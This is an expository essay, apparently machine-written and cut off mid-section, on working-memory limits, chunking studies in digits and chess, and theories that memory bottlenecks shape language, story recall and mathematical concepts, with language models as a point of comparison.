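# Working memory limits, high-level concepts, and whether machines need the same abstractions

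## What the question asks about working memory and high-level concepts

A person who hears a ten-digit telephone number and has to dial it a few seconds later seldom keeps ten separate digits in mind. It is easier to break the number into three or four short groups, and a familiar area code takes hardly any effort to remember. The psychologist Nelson Cowan observes in *George Miller's magical number of immediate memory in retrospect* (2015) that telephone numbers around the world typically have six to ten digits, arranged in groups of two to four.

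Working memory is the small store that keeps information ready for use over seconds while a person thinks, such as the digits of a telephone number between hearing and dialling them. Much of what people think about has far more detail than a telephone number. Someone deciding whether to take out a mortgage has to consider a lender, a sum, an interest rate, a repayment schedule and a house that the lender can seize if the payments stop. The word "mortgage" stands for that whole arrangement. It applies to millions of different loans, and it combines with other concepts as if it had no parts, as in "second mortgage" or "mortgage arrears". A high-level concept is one that, like this, drops the detail of particular cases, stands for many lower-level facts or parts, and can combine with other concepts.

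People can hold only a few things in working memory at once, which may be why they think in high-level concepts that each contain a lot of information. This explanation may be right, partly right, or have cause and effect backwards. The answer also matters for machines, because a computer with a far larger memory might not need the concepts that people rely on, or might form different ones.

### How psychologists measure working memory

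The capacity of working memory is the number of separate items it can hold and use correctly at one time. The oldest common measure is the span test. An examiner reads out a list of digits, often one per second, and the person repeats the list in order. The span is the longest list the person can repeat correctly.

A newer measure uses pictures and needs only one answer per trial. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) describes a version by the psychologists Steven Luck and Edward Vogel. People saw between one and twelve small coloured squares for a tenth of a second. After a blank of nine tenths of a second, they saw a second display and had to say whether it was identical or had one square in a new colour. They were nearly perfect with up to three squares, slightly worse with four, and much worse with more.

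Simple algebra converts such answers into an estimate of how many items a person holds in memory. Suppose a person holds K of the N squares and always notices when one of those K changes. When any other square changes, the person guesses, saying "changed" at the same rate F as on trials where nothing changed. The proportion of real changes reported is then H = K/N + (1 − K/N)F, so K = N(H − F)/(1 − F). Someone who reports 60 per cent of the changes among eight squares, and wrongly reports a change on 20 per cent of the unchanged displays, has a K of four. The formula assumes that a square is either in memory or out of it, which some researchers dispute.

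### Seven items or four

The figure most people have heard is seven, from Miller (1956), *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. The paper's more important question was what the limit applies to. One candidate was information measured in bits, where one bit is the amount needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so a span of seven digits comes to about 23 bits. A word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits. If memory were limited to 23 bits, people should be able to remember only two or three such words.

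In the experiment Miller relied on, people could remember about nine binary digits (ones and zeros) but only about five one-syllable English words. Nine binary digits hold 9 bits of information and five of those words hold about 50, so the amount of information in memory rose more than fivefold while the number of items fell by less than half. Miller concluded that immediate memory has a limit on the number of items, which he called chunks, and hardly any on how much each chunk contains. This finding makes memory limits a plausible explanation of concepts, since a person can hold more in mind by putting more into each chunk.

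Cowan's lower estimate, about four, comes from tests that leave people no chance to rehearse (silently repeat) items or build bigger groups, either because too much arrives at once or because something else occupies them. He looked for such tests because people can do both in an ordinary span test. On his account, someone might get eight items right by rehearsing five and holding the other three in attention, so the score would combine the two.

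He and his colleagues ran one such test in 1999. Adults played a game of matching pictures whose names rhymed while lists of digits, which they were told to ignore, played over headphones. The game vanished sixteen times in a session, each time just after a list had ended, and the players had to key in the digits from that list. They put an average of 3.51 digits in the right positions, compared with 5.43 when they had listened to the lists. The lower figure also stayed the same however long the list was, as would be expected if the store was full.

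Results from other laboratory tasks are similar. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, a paper on memory for mixed sets of items, reviews experiments in which people who could not rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or word pairs learned thoroughly beforehand. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, Cowan (2010) puts the range for young adults at three to five meaningful items. Individual results in the ignored-digits test varied more widely, from about two to almost six.

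Miller seems not to have minded the correction. He wrote in a January 2000 e-mail, which Cowan prints in his retrospect, that he had known in 1954 of tests giving a figure of only about four. He suspected that people reached the standard seven by combining a rehearsed first part of the list with a last part still echoing in the ear. He had kept to seven because of other results in his paper, on how many tones or loudnesses people can tell apart. He also passed on a remark by Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who worked on the same problem, that "George had the right idea, but the wrong number."

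Researchers still disagree about what exactly runs out. Some think working memory has a fixed number of places, and an item either gets one or does not. Others think it is a resource that people can spread over any number of items, with each item becoming vaguer as its share shrinks. The 1999 data complicate the question further. When Cowan and his colleagues gave credit for any correct digit, whatever its position, adults scored over 90 per cent on lists of four to six digits. Guessing explains some of that score, because each digit could occur only once in a list, but the result still suggests that people often remembered the digits and forgot their order.

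Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found much the same with words. People made more mistakes as lists grew longer, but they mostly gave other words from the same list and very rarely words from outside it. He argues that the limit is on temporary bindings, the links that tie a word to its place. If he is right, "about four items" means something like "about four items that a person can keep apart from one another". This matters more for a theory of concepts than whether the limit is four or seven.

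### Chunks and abstractions

A chunk is a group of familiar parts that memory treats as one item. Cowan defines it by association: the parts have strong links to one another and much weaker links to anything else in use at the time. His example, which he adapts from Miller, is the letter string "fbicbsibmirs". To a reader who does not know American institutions it is twelve letters. A reader who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has four things to remember, and four is about what working memory will take. (How far people can push this with practice is a matter for the next section.)

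The definition has a weak point, because a claim that people hold four chunks means little without a way to tell where one chunk ends and the next begins. An experimenter who works out the size of the chunks by assuming there are four has not shown that people hold four. Pauses help locate the boundaries, since people tend to recite the members of a chunk quickly and hesitate between chunks. Cowan concedes that few researchers had measured chunks directly. His evidence is reasonable but indirect, and rests on procedures that should prevent grouping and on the agreement between the figures that very different procedures give.

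An abstraction is a representation that drops detail and so applies to many cases. Abstractions and chunks are easy to confuse because both reduce what a person has to hold in working memory, but they do so in different ways, and a mind can have either one without the other.

A person's own telephone number is a chunk but not an abstraction. It comes to mind as a single thing, but it keeps every digit and belongs to only one telephone line. Luck and Vogel found something comparable in vision. When they showed people bars that could differ in size, orientation, colour and the presence of a gap, people retained all four features of a bar as easily as any one of them, so the features were grouped in memory without any being lost.

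The colour red is an abstraction but not a chunk. Someone sorting laundry treats a sock, a towel and a shirt alike as red, and ignores their size, fabric and owner. "Red" covers any number of cases, but it does not stand for a set of smaller items grouped together. Psychologists once used the word "abstraction" for a similar kind of selective attention. Miller recounts an experiment in which people briefly saw a display with three attributes and reported one of them more accurately if they knew beforehand which one to report.

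The concept "mortgage" binds a lender, a borrower, a loan and a house into one arrangement. It also leaves out who the lender is and how much the house cost. Evidence about chunks, such as the telephone number example, shows that people pack familiar parts together when memory is short, but it does not show why they have ideas that apply to cases they have never met.

### What "explains" could mean

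The modest version of the claim that memory limits explain high-level concepts is that concepts help people cope with limited memory. To test it, one could give people a problem with more detail than they can hold in memory, teach the relevant concept to half of them, and let some in each half take notes. If the concept helps a great deal without notes and much less with them, it was relieving memory. If it helps just as much when all the facts are on paper, its value lies elsewhere, perhaps in showing which facts matter. The modest version already has good support in the case of chunks. People can repeat the five words in Miller's example, which contain about fifteen speech sounds, but nobody could repeat fifteen unrelated sounds.

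Showing that high-level concepts are useful when working memory is limited does not show that the limit caused them to arise, whether as one person learns or as the species evolved. Words are convenient units for memory, but children also need them to talk to other people. The right experiment would vary a learner's memory while keeping its experience, time and goals the same. The causal claim gains support if learners with less memory form more general concepts. It loses support if memory makes no difference, or if less memory only leads to fewer and poorer concepts. Comparing people with high and low memory spans is a weaker test because they differ in other ways too.

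The strongest version of the claim is that a mind without the limit would not have high-level concepts. Evidence for it would be a learner with ample memory that does its tasks by storing particular cases and never forms the general idea. One clear example of a learner that does form the general idea would refute it, provided that the learner really is free of the limit. Such an example would not refute the claim about origins, because a small memory could have produced concepts in human beings while some other pressure produces the same concepts in other learners.

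### Language models and the four answers

Testing the boldest version requires a mind with a different memory from ours, and language models are the nearest thing available. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its context window is the span of text, counted in tokens, that it can read at once. The widest windows now hold a million tokens or more, roughly the length of several novels, and the text stays there word for word without rehearsal. But a long window does not guarantee a large capacity in the sense that applies to people, which is the number of separate items they can hold and use correctly at one time.

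There are four main answers to why minds have high-level concepts. The first is that they come from memory limits, because a mind that can hold only a few items does better if each one stands for a lot. The second is that they come from limited time, computation and communication, which would make shortcuts and short descriptions useful even to a mind that forgot nothing. The third is that concepts follow the structure of the world, so any capable learner would arrive at them whatever the size of its memory. The fourth is the reverse of the first, that general concepts cause the memory limit, because a mind that builds its thoughts from reusable parts tends to mix them up when it holds several at once.

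## How chunking stretches working memory

If a small memory gives people a reason to form concepts, then packing several things into one item must free some room for others. Psychologists have studied this in detail, mostly with digits, words and chess pieces. Their results support the idea that chunking stretches memory, but they also show that a chunk is very different from a general concept.

### Recognizing, holding and unpacking

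The usual account comes from *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973). A person first recognizes a familiar pattern, or chunk, such as the letters FBI, by matching it to something in long-term memory. Working memory then holds only a label for the chunk. The label points to the letters in long-term memory and takes up one place in working memory, however large the chunk is. To recall the chunk, the person uses the label to retrieve its parts. Chase and Simon estimated that it takes about two seconds to recognize a chunk and store its label, and a few tenths of a second to retrieve each further part.

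Computer programs have simulated this process since 1959. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (Bennett and Gobet, 2025) describes a recent one, CogAct, whose long-term memory is a branching network of tests. Suppose the network has a node for A and, below it, a node for AB. When the input is ABC, the program checks for an A and moves down, checks for a B and moves down again, and finds no further test that fits. It recognizes the input as AB and places a pointer to that node in short-term memory. Short-term memory is a queue with a fixed number of places, typically between two and nine for each type of input, and a new pointer pushes out the oldest.

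The program learns in two ways. If the input contains everything the node stores plus more, the program adds a piece to the node, so the chunk grows. If the input conflicts with the node, the program adds a new branch so that it can tell more patterns apart. Both steps add detail to long-term memory without removing any.

### Recoding a string of digits

In *The Magical Number Seven*, Miller used "recoding" to mean grouping the input, giving each group a new name and remembering the names. His example is a string of eighteen binary digits, far more than anyone in the experiment could repeat after one presentation. Split into threes, the string reads 101 000 100 111 001 110. There are eight possible groups of three, and ordinary binary counting names them 0 to 7: 000 is 0, 001 is 1 and 111 is 7.

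| Grouping | What the person remembers | Items | Bits per item | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101000100111001110 | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Pairs | 2 2 0 2 1 3 0 3 2 | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| Threes | 5 0 4 7 1 6 | 6 | 3 | 18 |

The recoded list still contains 18 bits of information, because a 5 can only mean 101. The task gets easier because working memory is limited mainly by the number of items it can hold. But the person has to learn eight names beforehand and translate quickly enough to keep up with the original list.

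In an experiment that Miller reports, Sidney Smith tested twenty people who could repeat about nine binary digits and about seven octal digits (0 to 7). Each then spent five or ten minutes learning to recode binary digits in groups of two, three, four or five. Every scheme increased the number of binary digits they could repeat, but by less than Smith and Miller had expected. For instance, since each octal digit stands for three binary digits, people who could repeat seven octal digits should have been able to repeat 21 binary ones. The shortfall was larger for larger groups. Miller thought that people missed part of the next group while they were still working out the name of the last one.

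Smith then drilled himself on each scheme in turn. He could remember twelve octal digits, and he reached 24 binary digits by grouping them in pairs, 36 in threes and about 40 in fours or fives. The gain levelled off because fours are numbered up to 15 and fives up to 31, so their names often take two decimal digits, and twelve decimal digits carry only about 40 bits.

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student whose digit span rose from an ordinary seven to 79 after more than 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and read groups of three or four digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. He also learned to combine these groups into larger ones. He had stored many number patterns in long-term memory and learned a reliable way to retrieve them. Neither helped him with letters, for which his span stayed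 at about six. This suggests that practice had not enlarged his working memory in general.

### Chess players and random boards

Chase and Simon studied chunks that people had acquired while learning chess. A master, a strong amateur and a beginner looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. When the position came from the middle of a real game and had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about sixteen correctly on the first try, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters put the pieces on random squares, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and skill made no difference.

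The master's score was lower than the near-perfect recall that the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found in masters. Some of the positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained that he could not make sense of them. With nine new positions that avoided this, the three players scored 81, 49 and 33 per cent. The master recognized the game in four of the nine, but he scored 83 per cent on those and 79 per cent on the rest, so knowing the game hardly helped.

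Chase and Simon also worked out a way to tell where one chunk ends and the next begins. They had the players copy some positions that stayed in view, glancing back whenever they liked, and treated the pieces placed after a single glance as one chunk. The gaps between these pieces were seldom longer than two seconds, so they used two seconds as the boundary between chunks in the memory task. Pieces placed within that time of each other tended to be neighbours, share a colour or type, or defend each other. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related only a little more often than chance would predict. The relations within chunks were very similar in the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.89. A later replication, *Expert Chess Memory*, also supports the two-second boundary, though its masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study.

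The number of chunks fits the theory less well. If everyone's working memory holds about the same number, the master should have larger chunks but no more of them. His chunks in middle-game positions averaged 2.5 pieces against the beginner's 1.9, but he also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 against 5.3. Some of the extra chunks may be an artefact. After placing the groups they remembered, the players worked out where other pieces ought to be, and the master did more of this working out than the others. Chase and Simon tried to exclude this second phase by looking for long pauses and errors, but accepted that they might have missed some of it.

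Chess masters recall random boards slightly better than weaker players do, although psychology textbooks said for more than twenty years that they had no advantage. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed thirteen experiments and found that the strongest group had beaten the weakest in all but the 1973 study. If skill made no difference, a result this one-sided would occur less than twice in a thousand times. An extra 400 points on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players, was associated with recalling about one more piece on a random board and about five more on one from a real game.

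Their explanation is that a random board sometimes contains a familiar pattern by chance, and someone who knows more patterns will spot more of them. In their simulations, recall of random boards improved as the program learned more chunks. In their experiments, masters did not seem to guess more than weaker players, but they may have known the layout of the board better. The finding is awkward for theories that explain chess memory by high-level understanding, because a random board has no plan to understand.

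Chess chunks also seem very specific. Masters recall less of a position when experimenters show it in mirror image, which suggests that a chunk is a particular pattern on particular squares. Someone who remembered the board through general ideas, such as "a row of pawns protecting each other", should recall the mirror image just as well. The usual estimate is that a master knows about 50,000 chunks.

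### Compression or reconstruction

Miller's recoded string contained as many bits as the original because every group of three digits was equally likely. Most real material has regularities, which allow a shorter code. Suppose that 111 makes up half of all the groups and the other seven are equally common. A code that gives 111 a very short name then needs only about 2.4 bits per group on average instead of 3, so six groups take about 14 bits instead of 18. Shortening a code in this way is called compression, which is lossless if every digit can be recovered and lossy otherwise.

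Some psychologists think of a chunk as a unit in a compressed code. Mathy and Feldman (2012), in *What's Magic About Magic Numbers?*, gave people lists of digits that contained regular runs and found that how many digits they could recall depended on the list's length after compression. They put the real limit at three or four chunks, equivalent to about seven digits in a typical list. Brady, Konkle and Alvarez (2009), in *Compression in Visual Working Memory*, found a similar effect in vision. People remembered more colours from displays in which some colours appeared together more often than others than they did from random displays.

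In *Chunking as a Rational Strategy for Lossy Data Compression in Visual Working Memory*, Nassar, Helmers and Frank (2018) proposed that people save space in memory by storing similar colours together, with some loss of detail. Two shades of green, for example, might be stored as one intermediate green. This leaves more room for other colours but makes the two shades seem more alike in memory than they were. This kind of chunk is closer to an abstraction because it keeps what the shades have in common and drops the difference.

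Norris and Kalm (2021), in *Chunking and Data Compression in Verbal Short-Term Memory*, offer a different explanation. Working memory may keep a trace of every item, and the traces may deteriorate. Knowledge of familiar groups then helps people reconstruct the unclear items, as when someone who remembers F, B and an unclear third letter fills in the I. On this account, the chunk exists only in long-term memory, and the contents of working memory are not compressed. They think this may explain much of the benefit of chunking, although they accept that compression sometimes happens too.

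Memory for the other items on the list can help distinguish the two explanations. If FBI takes up one place instead of three, it leaves more room for the other letters, so people should remember those better too. They should see no such benefit if FBI is merely easier to repair. Thalmann, Souza and Oberauer (2019) found that people did remember the other items better, but only when the chunk came early in the list. Replacement predicts this, because a chunk at the end comes too late to make room for items that people have already stored.

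Repair probably happens as well. Norris, Kalm and Hall (2020) found signs of it with chunks of two words and signs of compression with chunks of three. Chess players also reconstruct when they place a piece where it would make sense. De Groot noted that a person could get more than 44 per cent of a position right just by setting out an average one.

The difference matters for the theory that memory limits lead to concepts. If chunks only help people repair their memories, they make recall more accurate but free no room for thinking about something else. The theory requires at least some compression, and the results for early chunks suggest that some occurs.

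### How neurons might form chunks

These accounts mostly concern groups that people already know. But people can also group items they have never seen together, and slight pauses between groups in a new list are enough to improve recall. *Synaptic Theory of Chunking in Working Memory* (Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks, 2026) proposes a model of how the brain might form such groups.

Each item in the model has its own cluster of neurons. A cluster stays in memory by firing in short bursts, with gaps while other clusters fire. Each burst briefly strengthens the connections within the cluster, which allows it to fire again after the gap. If there are too many clusters, the gaps become too long and some clusters stop firing. In a simulation of the model, only four of six items stayed in memory.

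The model adds chunking neurons, which form their own clusters. When a pause follows the third item, a chunking cluster becomes active and silences the three item clusters. Those items are still recoverable because a slower form of strengthening in their connections takes tens of seconds to fade. Silencing them makes room for the next three items. After another pause, a second chunking cluster silences those item clusters too, leaving only the two chunking clusters active.

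To recall the first group, the network suppresses the first chunking cluster, and the group's three items begin to fire again. The second chunking cluster is still active, so four clusters are firing in turn, which is the most the network can sustain. The network then silences the first group again and releases the second. This lets it recall all six items without exceeding its basic capacity.

A chunking cluster can also silence other chunking clusters, which produces chunks of chunks. For example, eight items can form four pairs, which can form two larger groups. After the list ends, only the clusters for the two larger groups are active. Opening the first group releases its two pairs, so three clusters are active, one for each pair and one for the second group. Opening the first pair then releases its two items, so the active clusters are those for the two items, the unopened pair and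 the unopened group, again four in total.

The same counting gives a general limit. Let C be the basic capacity. A hierarchy with K levels and c units in each group stores c^K items. To recall one group of items, the network must keep all c of them active, along with c − 1 unopened units at each of the K − 1 levels above. The total, c + (K − 1)(c − 1), cannot exceed C. Groups of two store the most items because they permit the most levels, K = C − 1. *Hierarchical Working Memory and a New Magic Number* (Zhong, Katkov and Tsodyks, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives the resulting maximum as M* = 2^(C−1).

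For a basic capacity, C, of four, the formula gives a limit of eight items. The limit changes sharply with C, from four items at a capacity of three to sixteen at a capacity of five. Cowan's range for young adults is three to five, so comparing individuals would be a demanding test of the formula.

Zhong and colleagues compared the prediction with a 1950 experiment in which Miller and Jennifer Selfridge asked people to recall texts ranging from random words to normal English. The longest text that people could recall perfectly seemed to level off at about eight words, and replications in Danish and Hindi showed similar trends. These figures are estimates because people in the original study did not, on average, recall even the shortest texts perfectly, so the researchers had to extend a straight line beyond the data.

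They also looked at recordings from single neurons in epilepsy patients watching film clips. Some neurons responded to cuts. About 130 milliseconds after their activity peaked, the average activity of the other neurons dipped and then gradually rose. Chunking neurons that silenced a group and made room for new items would have a similar effect.

The journal eLife, which published the paper together with its reviews, called the derivation of the larger capacity solid but the biological grounding and tests incomplete. The reviewers mainly objected that the model leaves the hardest part, controlling when each chunking cluster switches on and off, to an outside controller. In the simulations, the researchers set the controller's signals by hand. One reviewer knew of no evidence that working memory relies on cyclic bursts. Another pointed out that an overloaded model seems to lose the newest items,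 whereas people tend to remember the newest ones best. Other models do reproduce this advantage for new items, including Soni and Frank's model of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia.

The comparisons with data did not persuade the reviewers either. The neural recordings came from a study of memory for events, and one reviewer thought that many networks with some inhibition and a rebound could produce the same dip and rise. The model also does not explain the main result of the 1950 experiment, that people remember more words when a text is closer to normal English. The capacity formula is less open to doubt than the rest, because it assumes only that the number of active units is limited and that unopened units must stay active. Whether people organize lists in pairs of pairs is unknown.

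Nothing in the model makes its chunks general, either. A chunking cluster groups whatever came before the pause, so it would group three unrelated items as readily as three words that belong together.

### From chunks to variables

In *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo*, a doctoral thesis on how people learn sequences, Wu (2025) treats chunking and abstraction as processes that build on each other. In the first part, on chunking, people doing a reaction-time task learned the groups that recurred in a sequence and balanced speed against accuracy. Wu then built a model that learns recurring groups and reads the sequence one chunk at a time. The model can gradually build a hierarchy by reusing its chunks as parts of larger ones.

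A second model adds abstraction by replacing chunks that appear in similar contexts with a variable, a placeholder that any of those chunks can fill. It then continues to form chunks, which can now contain variables as well as particular items.

If a learner can only form chunks and has often read "add the salt and stir", "add the cream and stir" and "add the flour and stir", it may store all three phrases whole. With more practice it will recognize them faster, but it will have nothing that covers a fourth ingredient. A learner that also abstracts can form the pattern "add the X and stir" by noticing that salt, cream and flour fill the same place. If milk appears elsewhere in the same places as cream, this learner has some reason to accept "add the milk and stir" without having read it.

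The X is an abstraction. The pattern that contains it is also a chunk, and it can become part of a larger chunk, such as a recipe for sauce. Wu also found that people use abstract patterns to remember sequences more efficiently and apply them to new sequences. So abstraction can save memory too, but it requires the learner to compare chunks, and making chunks larger doesn't do that.

Bennett and Gobet give chunking a larger part in concept learning. Their program learned categories in literature, chess and music from the raw material, without hand-designed features, by linking chunks to names. If a pattern of notes and the word "Mozart" are both in short-term memory, the program can connect them in long-term memory. A new piece later activates many chunks, and the program's confidence in each composer is that composer's share of the total activation. It might rate an unfamiliar Beethoven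 score as 60 per cent Mozart, 30 per cent Beethoven and 10 per cent Bach.

This shows that a system can classify new cases without a single general description of Mozart's style, using only many specific patterns and a way to add up their votes. But the chunks alone would not be enough, because the ability to generalize comes from the links and the voting. Bennett and Gobet say that if the linking mechanism were disabled, the program would still recognize patterns but could not learn any more categories. To link a pattern to a name, the program must also hold both in short-term memory at the same time, so it needs some working memory to learn concepts at all, and this does not mean that having less would help.

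## The case that memory limits give rise to high-level concepts

Chunking lets people do more with a small working memory, and a chunk can become part of a larger chunk. Some people conclude that the small size of working memory is why human thought is so full of high-level concepts. An informal forum post, *Draft/WIP: The Working Memory Hypothesis re: Intellectual Progress*, gives a plain version of the argument, though its author is mainly interested in what helps a research field make progress. It rests on four premises:

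1. People can combine only a few items at once. (The post puts the number at four to seven.)
2. Many useful ideas have far more parts than that.
3. Once people know a group of parts well, they can think of it as one unit, which takes up one place in working memory.
4. Units can be parts of larger units.

If all four are true, people who keep grouping details into units, and units into larger units, will reach ideas that nobody could reach otherwise. Over time their thinking will become hierarchical, with a few high-level concepts standing for many details.

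The post's example is an idea with 30 parts, which nobody can invent by thinking about all 30 separately. Someone who sees the parts as six groups of five, and those groups as two larger ones, has only two things to combine. Writing on a whiteboard also helps, but the author guesses that even then people can manage no more than about ten chunks.

Psychologists have good evidence that working memory is limited and that familiar chunks help people get around the limit. The post gives no evidence for its claim about whole fields of research. Others have worked out the argument in more detail for language, memory for stories and mathematics.

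### Understanding speech before it fades

Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The Now-or-Never bottleneck*, start from how quickly people forget what they have just heard. New sounds push out old ones almost at once, so a listener cannot store the sounds of a whole sentence and work out the meaning afterwards. The brain has to turn the sounds into something more compact, such as a word, before it forgets them. Memory for words is also limited, so the brain has to group them into phrases, and so on up to the meaning of the sentence. This process, which they call "Chunk-and-Pass" processing, produces a hierarchy because the same problem recurs at every level.

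On this account, someone who hears "the dog chased the cat" has forgotten the sounds of "dog" by the end of the sentence but still remembers the word. A little later, they may have forgotten the exact words too and remember only that a dog chased a cat.

Listeners cannot go back to the original sounds, so they have to interpret them correctly the first time, using predictions about what is coming. Christiansen and Chater think the same pressure helps explain why languages have several levels, with sentences made of meaningful words and words made of meaningless sounds.

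The journal published 28 commentaries with the article, some supportive and some not. One is titled "Memory limitations and chunking are variable and cannot explain language structure". In *Linguistics, cognitive psychology, and the now-or-never bottleneck*, Katzir and Endress questioned both the premise that listeners lose whatever they do not process quickly and the conclusions Christiansen and Chater drew from it. They noted that the premise rests on how fast sensory memory disappears in explicit memory tasks. If listeners keep more of the sound than those tasks suggest, they have less need to recode it at once.

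Part of the pressure in this theory comes from the speed of speech rather than the size of memory. A listener who could hold a hundred words in memory would still have to identify each word before its sound faded.

### Why words divide up meaning as they do

Futrell and Hahn (2025) expressed the idea mathematically in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*. People follow speech partly by predicting what comes next, with limited resources. Futrell and Hahn worked out what a language would look like if prediction took as little memory as possible.

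Their measure, predictive information, is the number of bits about the past that a predictor needs in order to predict the future as well as possible. To calculate it, let hₙ be the average uncertainty about the next letter, in bits, for a predictor that can see the previous n − 1 letters. As n grows, hₙ falls towards h, the uncertainty that remains however far back the predictor looks. Predictive information, E, is the sum of the gaps:

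E = (h₁ − h) + (h₂ − h) + (h₃ − h) + …

Suppose the uncertainty starts at 1.5 bits and eventually falls to 1. If seeing one previous letter brings it down to 1, E is 0.5. If it stays at 1.5 until the predictor can see three letters back, E is 1.5. The text is equally predictable in the end in both cases, but predicting it takes three times as much memory in the second.

Futrell and Hahn first applied the measure to tiny artificial languages that describe the results of three weighted coin flips. Each language has eight strings, one for each possible result. Half of the strings in two of these languages are:

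| Coins | Systematic language | Holistic language |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads, heads | aaa | aaa |
| heads, heads, tails | aab | bbb |
| heads, tails, heads | aba | bab |
| tails, heads, heads | baa | aba |

In the systematic language, each letter gives the result of one coin, while in the holistic language no part of a string means anything by itself. The systematic language has a predictive information of 2 bits, exactly the amount needed to track one's place in a cycle of four symbols (three letters and a marker between strings). The holistic language has 2.17 bits because its letters also depend on one another. Futrell and Hahn tried every assignment of the eight strings to the eight results, and only systematic languages reached the minimum.

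If two of the coins tend strongly enough to land the same way up, the best language instead has a separate letter for the independent coin and a two-letter "word" for the other two together.

The same principle could explain which features a single word covers. Fur, whiskers and a tail usually come together, and "cat" covers all of them without a separate part for each. The number of cats has little to do with their other features, and English marks it separately with "-s". Futrell and Hahn contrast this with an imaginary language in which "gol" means a cat's head and a dog's head, and "nar" means the two bodies. Predicting such a language takes more memory because it splits up features that go together.

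One test of the idea used people's ratings of how strongly English words involve each of the senses and parts of the body. The ratings were highly correlated with one another but not with whether a noun was plural. Ratings of the same word were also more closely related to each other than a verb's ratings were to those of its object.

In further simulations, the languages that needed the least memory kept the letters of a word together and nested closely related words inside larger phrases. One simulation used six features in two groups of three. Within each group, two features shared 1.32 bits of information and the third shared 0.37 bits with that pair, while the two groups shared only 0.07 bits with each other. The orders that needed the least memory kept every pair and every group together.

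Real languages also tend to have lower predictive information than scrambled versions of them. Futrell and Hahn shuffled the sounds within words in vocabulary lists from 61 languages, keeping the results roughly pronounceable, and predictive information rose every time. For English it rose from 8.10 to 9.77 bits. In 12 languages, real pairs of adjectives and nouns had lower predictive information than most versions with the meanings reassigned. Noun endings in five languages gave a similar result, though in Latin 11 to 13 per cent of the reassigned versions had lower predictive information than the real one.

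Word order also fits this account, since the orders of article, number, adjective and noun that need less memory tend to be more common across languages, with a correlation of −0.69. Saarland University (2025), where Hahn works, gives the German for "green five the cars" as an order that breaks the chain of predictions.

The coin simulations show that saving memory can be enough to favour word-like parts. But this memory is not obviously the store of three or four items, because predictive information is measured in bits, whereas the limit Miller described is on items. The comparisons with real languages are also correlational, and pressures other than memory could have made languages economical.

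The theory also relies on some structure in the world. Which features belong in one word depends on which ones occur together, so a creature with the same memory would do better with different words in a world where cats' heads came on dogs' bodies. Futrell and Hahn accept this and connect their theory to the idea that natural categories come from "the correlational structure of experience".

### How people summarize stories

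In *Random Tree Model of Meaningful Memory*, Zhong, Can and colleagues (2024) study the points that people remember from a story, which are much larger units than single words. They assume that someone who has understood a story remembers it as a tree. The top of the tree stands for the whole story, the next level for its main points, and lower levels for finer points, down to single clauses.

The model builds these trees at random. It takes the remembered clauses in order and places three boundaries among them, which gives up to four parts (fewer if two boundaries fall in the same place). It then splits each part the same way, stopping when a part is a single clause or fails to split. Zhong and colleagues chose four because it is Cowan's estimate of working memory capacity, and they assume people organize a story so that the summary of any part fits in working memory.

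To recall the story, a person starts at the top and works down, keeping the points along the way in working memory to keep track of their place. The size of working memory limits how far down they can go. The model sets this limit at four levels, counting the top, and assumes that the person uses one clause for each point reached. Three rounds of splitting give at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 points, so nobody should produce more than 64 clauses, however long the story is.

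Most recalls should be much shorter than that, because random splitting leaves many of the 64 places empty. The expected length is 64(1 − p), where p is the chance that a given place is empty. This gives about 8 clauses of recall if a person's tree contains ten clauses, about 22 if it contains fifty, and about 30 if it contains a hundred. As stories get longer, people's recalls should also get longer, but each clause should cover more of the story.

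The data came from 11 stories of 19 to 194 clauses, mostly from the group's earlier *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023). The stories were spoken accounts of personal experiences, or variations on them by the language model GPT-4. A hundred people read each story on a screen and wrote down as much as they could remember. GPT-4 divided their recall into clauses and matched each clause to the part of the story it covered. The average length of recall and the average amount of story covered by each recalled clause were both close to the predictions, although the researchers had not adjusted either of the model's two values, both four, to fit the data.

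The fit is good for such a simple model, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. Zhong and colleagues couldn't independently measure how many clauses were in a person's tree, so they used the number of story clauses that the person's recall covered, which was about half of the story's clauses. The model therefore predicts one feature of a recall from another. Matching recalls to story clauses is also partly subjective. People who checked the matches disagreed substantially about the most abstract clauses, and a second language model, DeepSeek, matched some clauses differently, though the overall pattern stayed the same.

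The limit of 64 is also untested. If half of the longest story went into the tree, the model predicts about 30 clauses, less than half the limit.

A better test of the role of memory would compare individuals. The maximum number of clauses in a retelling is K^(D−1), where K is the number of parts in each split and D is the number of levels. If K and D both equal a person's working memory capacity, someone with a capacity of three can produce at most 9 clauses, while someone with a capacity of five could in principle produce 625. Both capacities are within the normal range, so people should differ greatly in how they retell a long story. Zhong and colleagues averaged over many people and did not test this.

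The model also assumes that the tree of summaries already exists. It describes how a person with a small working memory would use the tree, but not how people build it while they read.

### New notation in mathematics

Mathematics has written records of people looking for better units. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, argues that human limits have helped drive the invention of mathematical abstractions. Mathematicians usually attack a problem by combining methods they already have. Sometimes they reach a bottleneck, where further effort brings less and less progress. Aenugu treats this as a sign that it may be worth looking for a new way to represent the problem.

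She describes three forms the signal can take. Tedium comes from long, repetitive work, and frustration comes from attempts that keep failing. Planning failure happens when someone cannot find a solution within the number of steps they can plan ahead.

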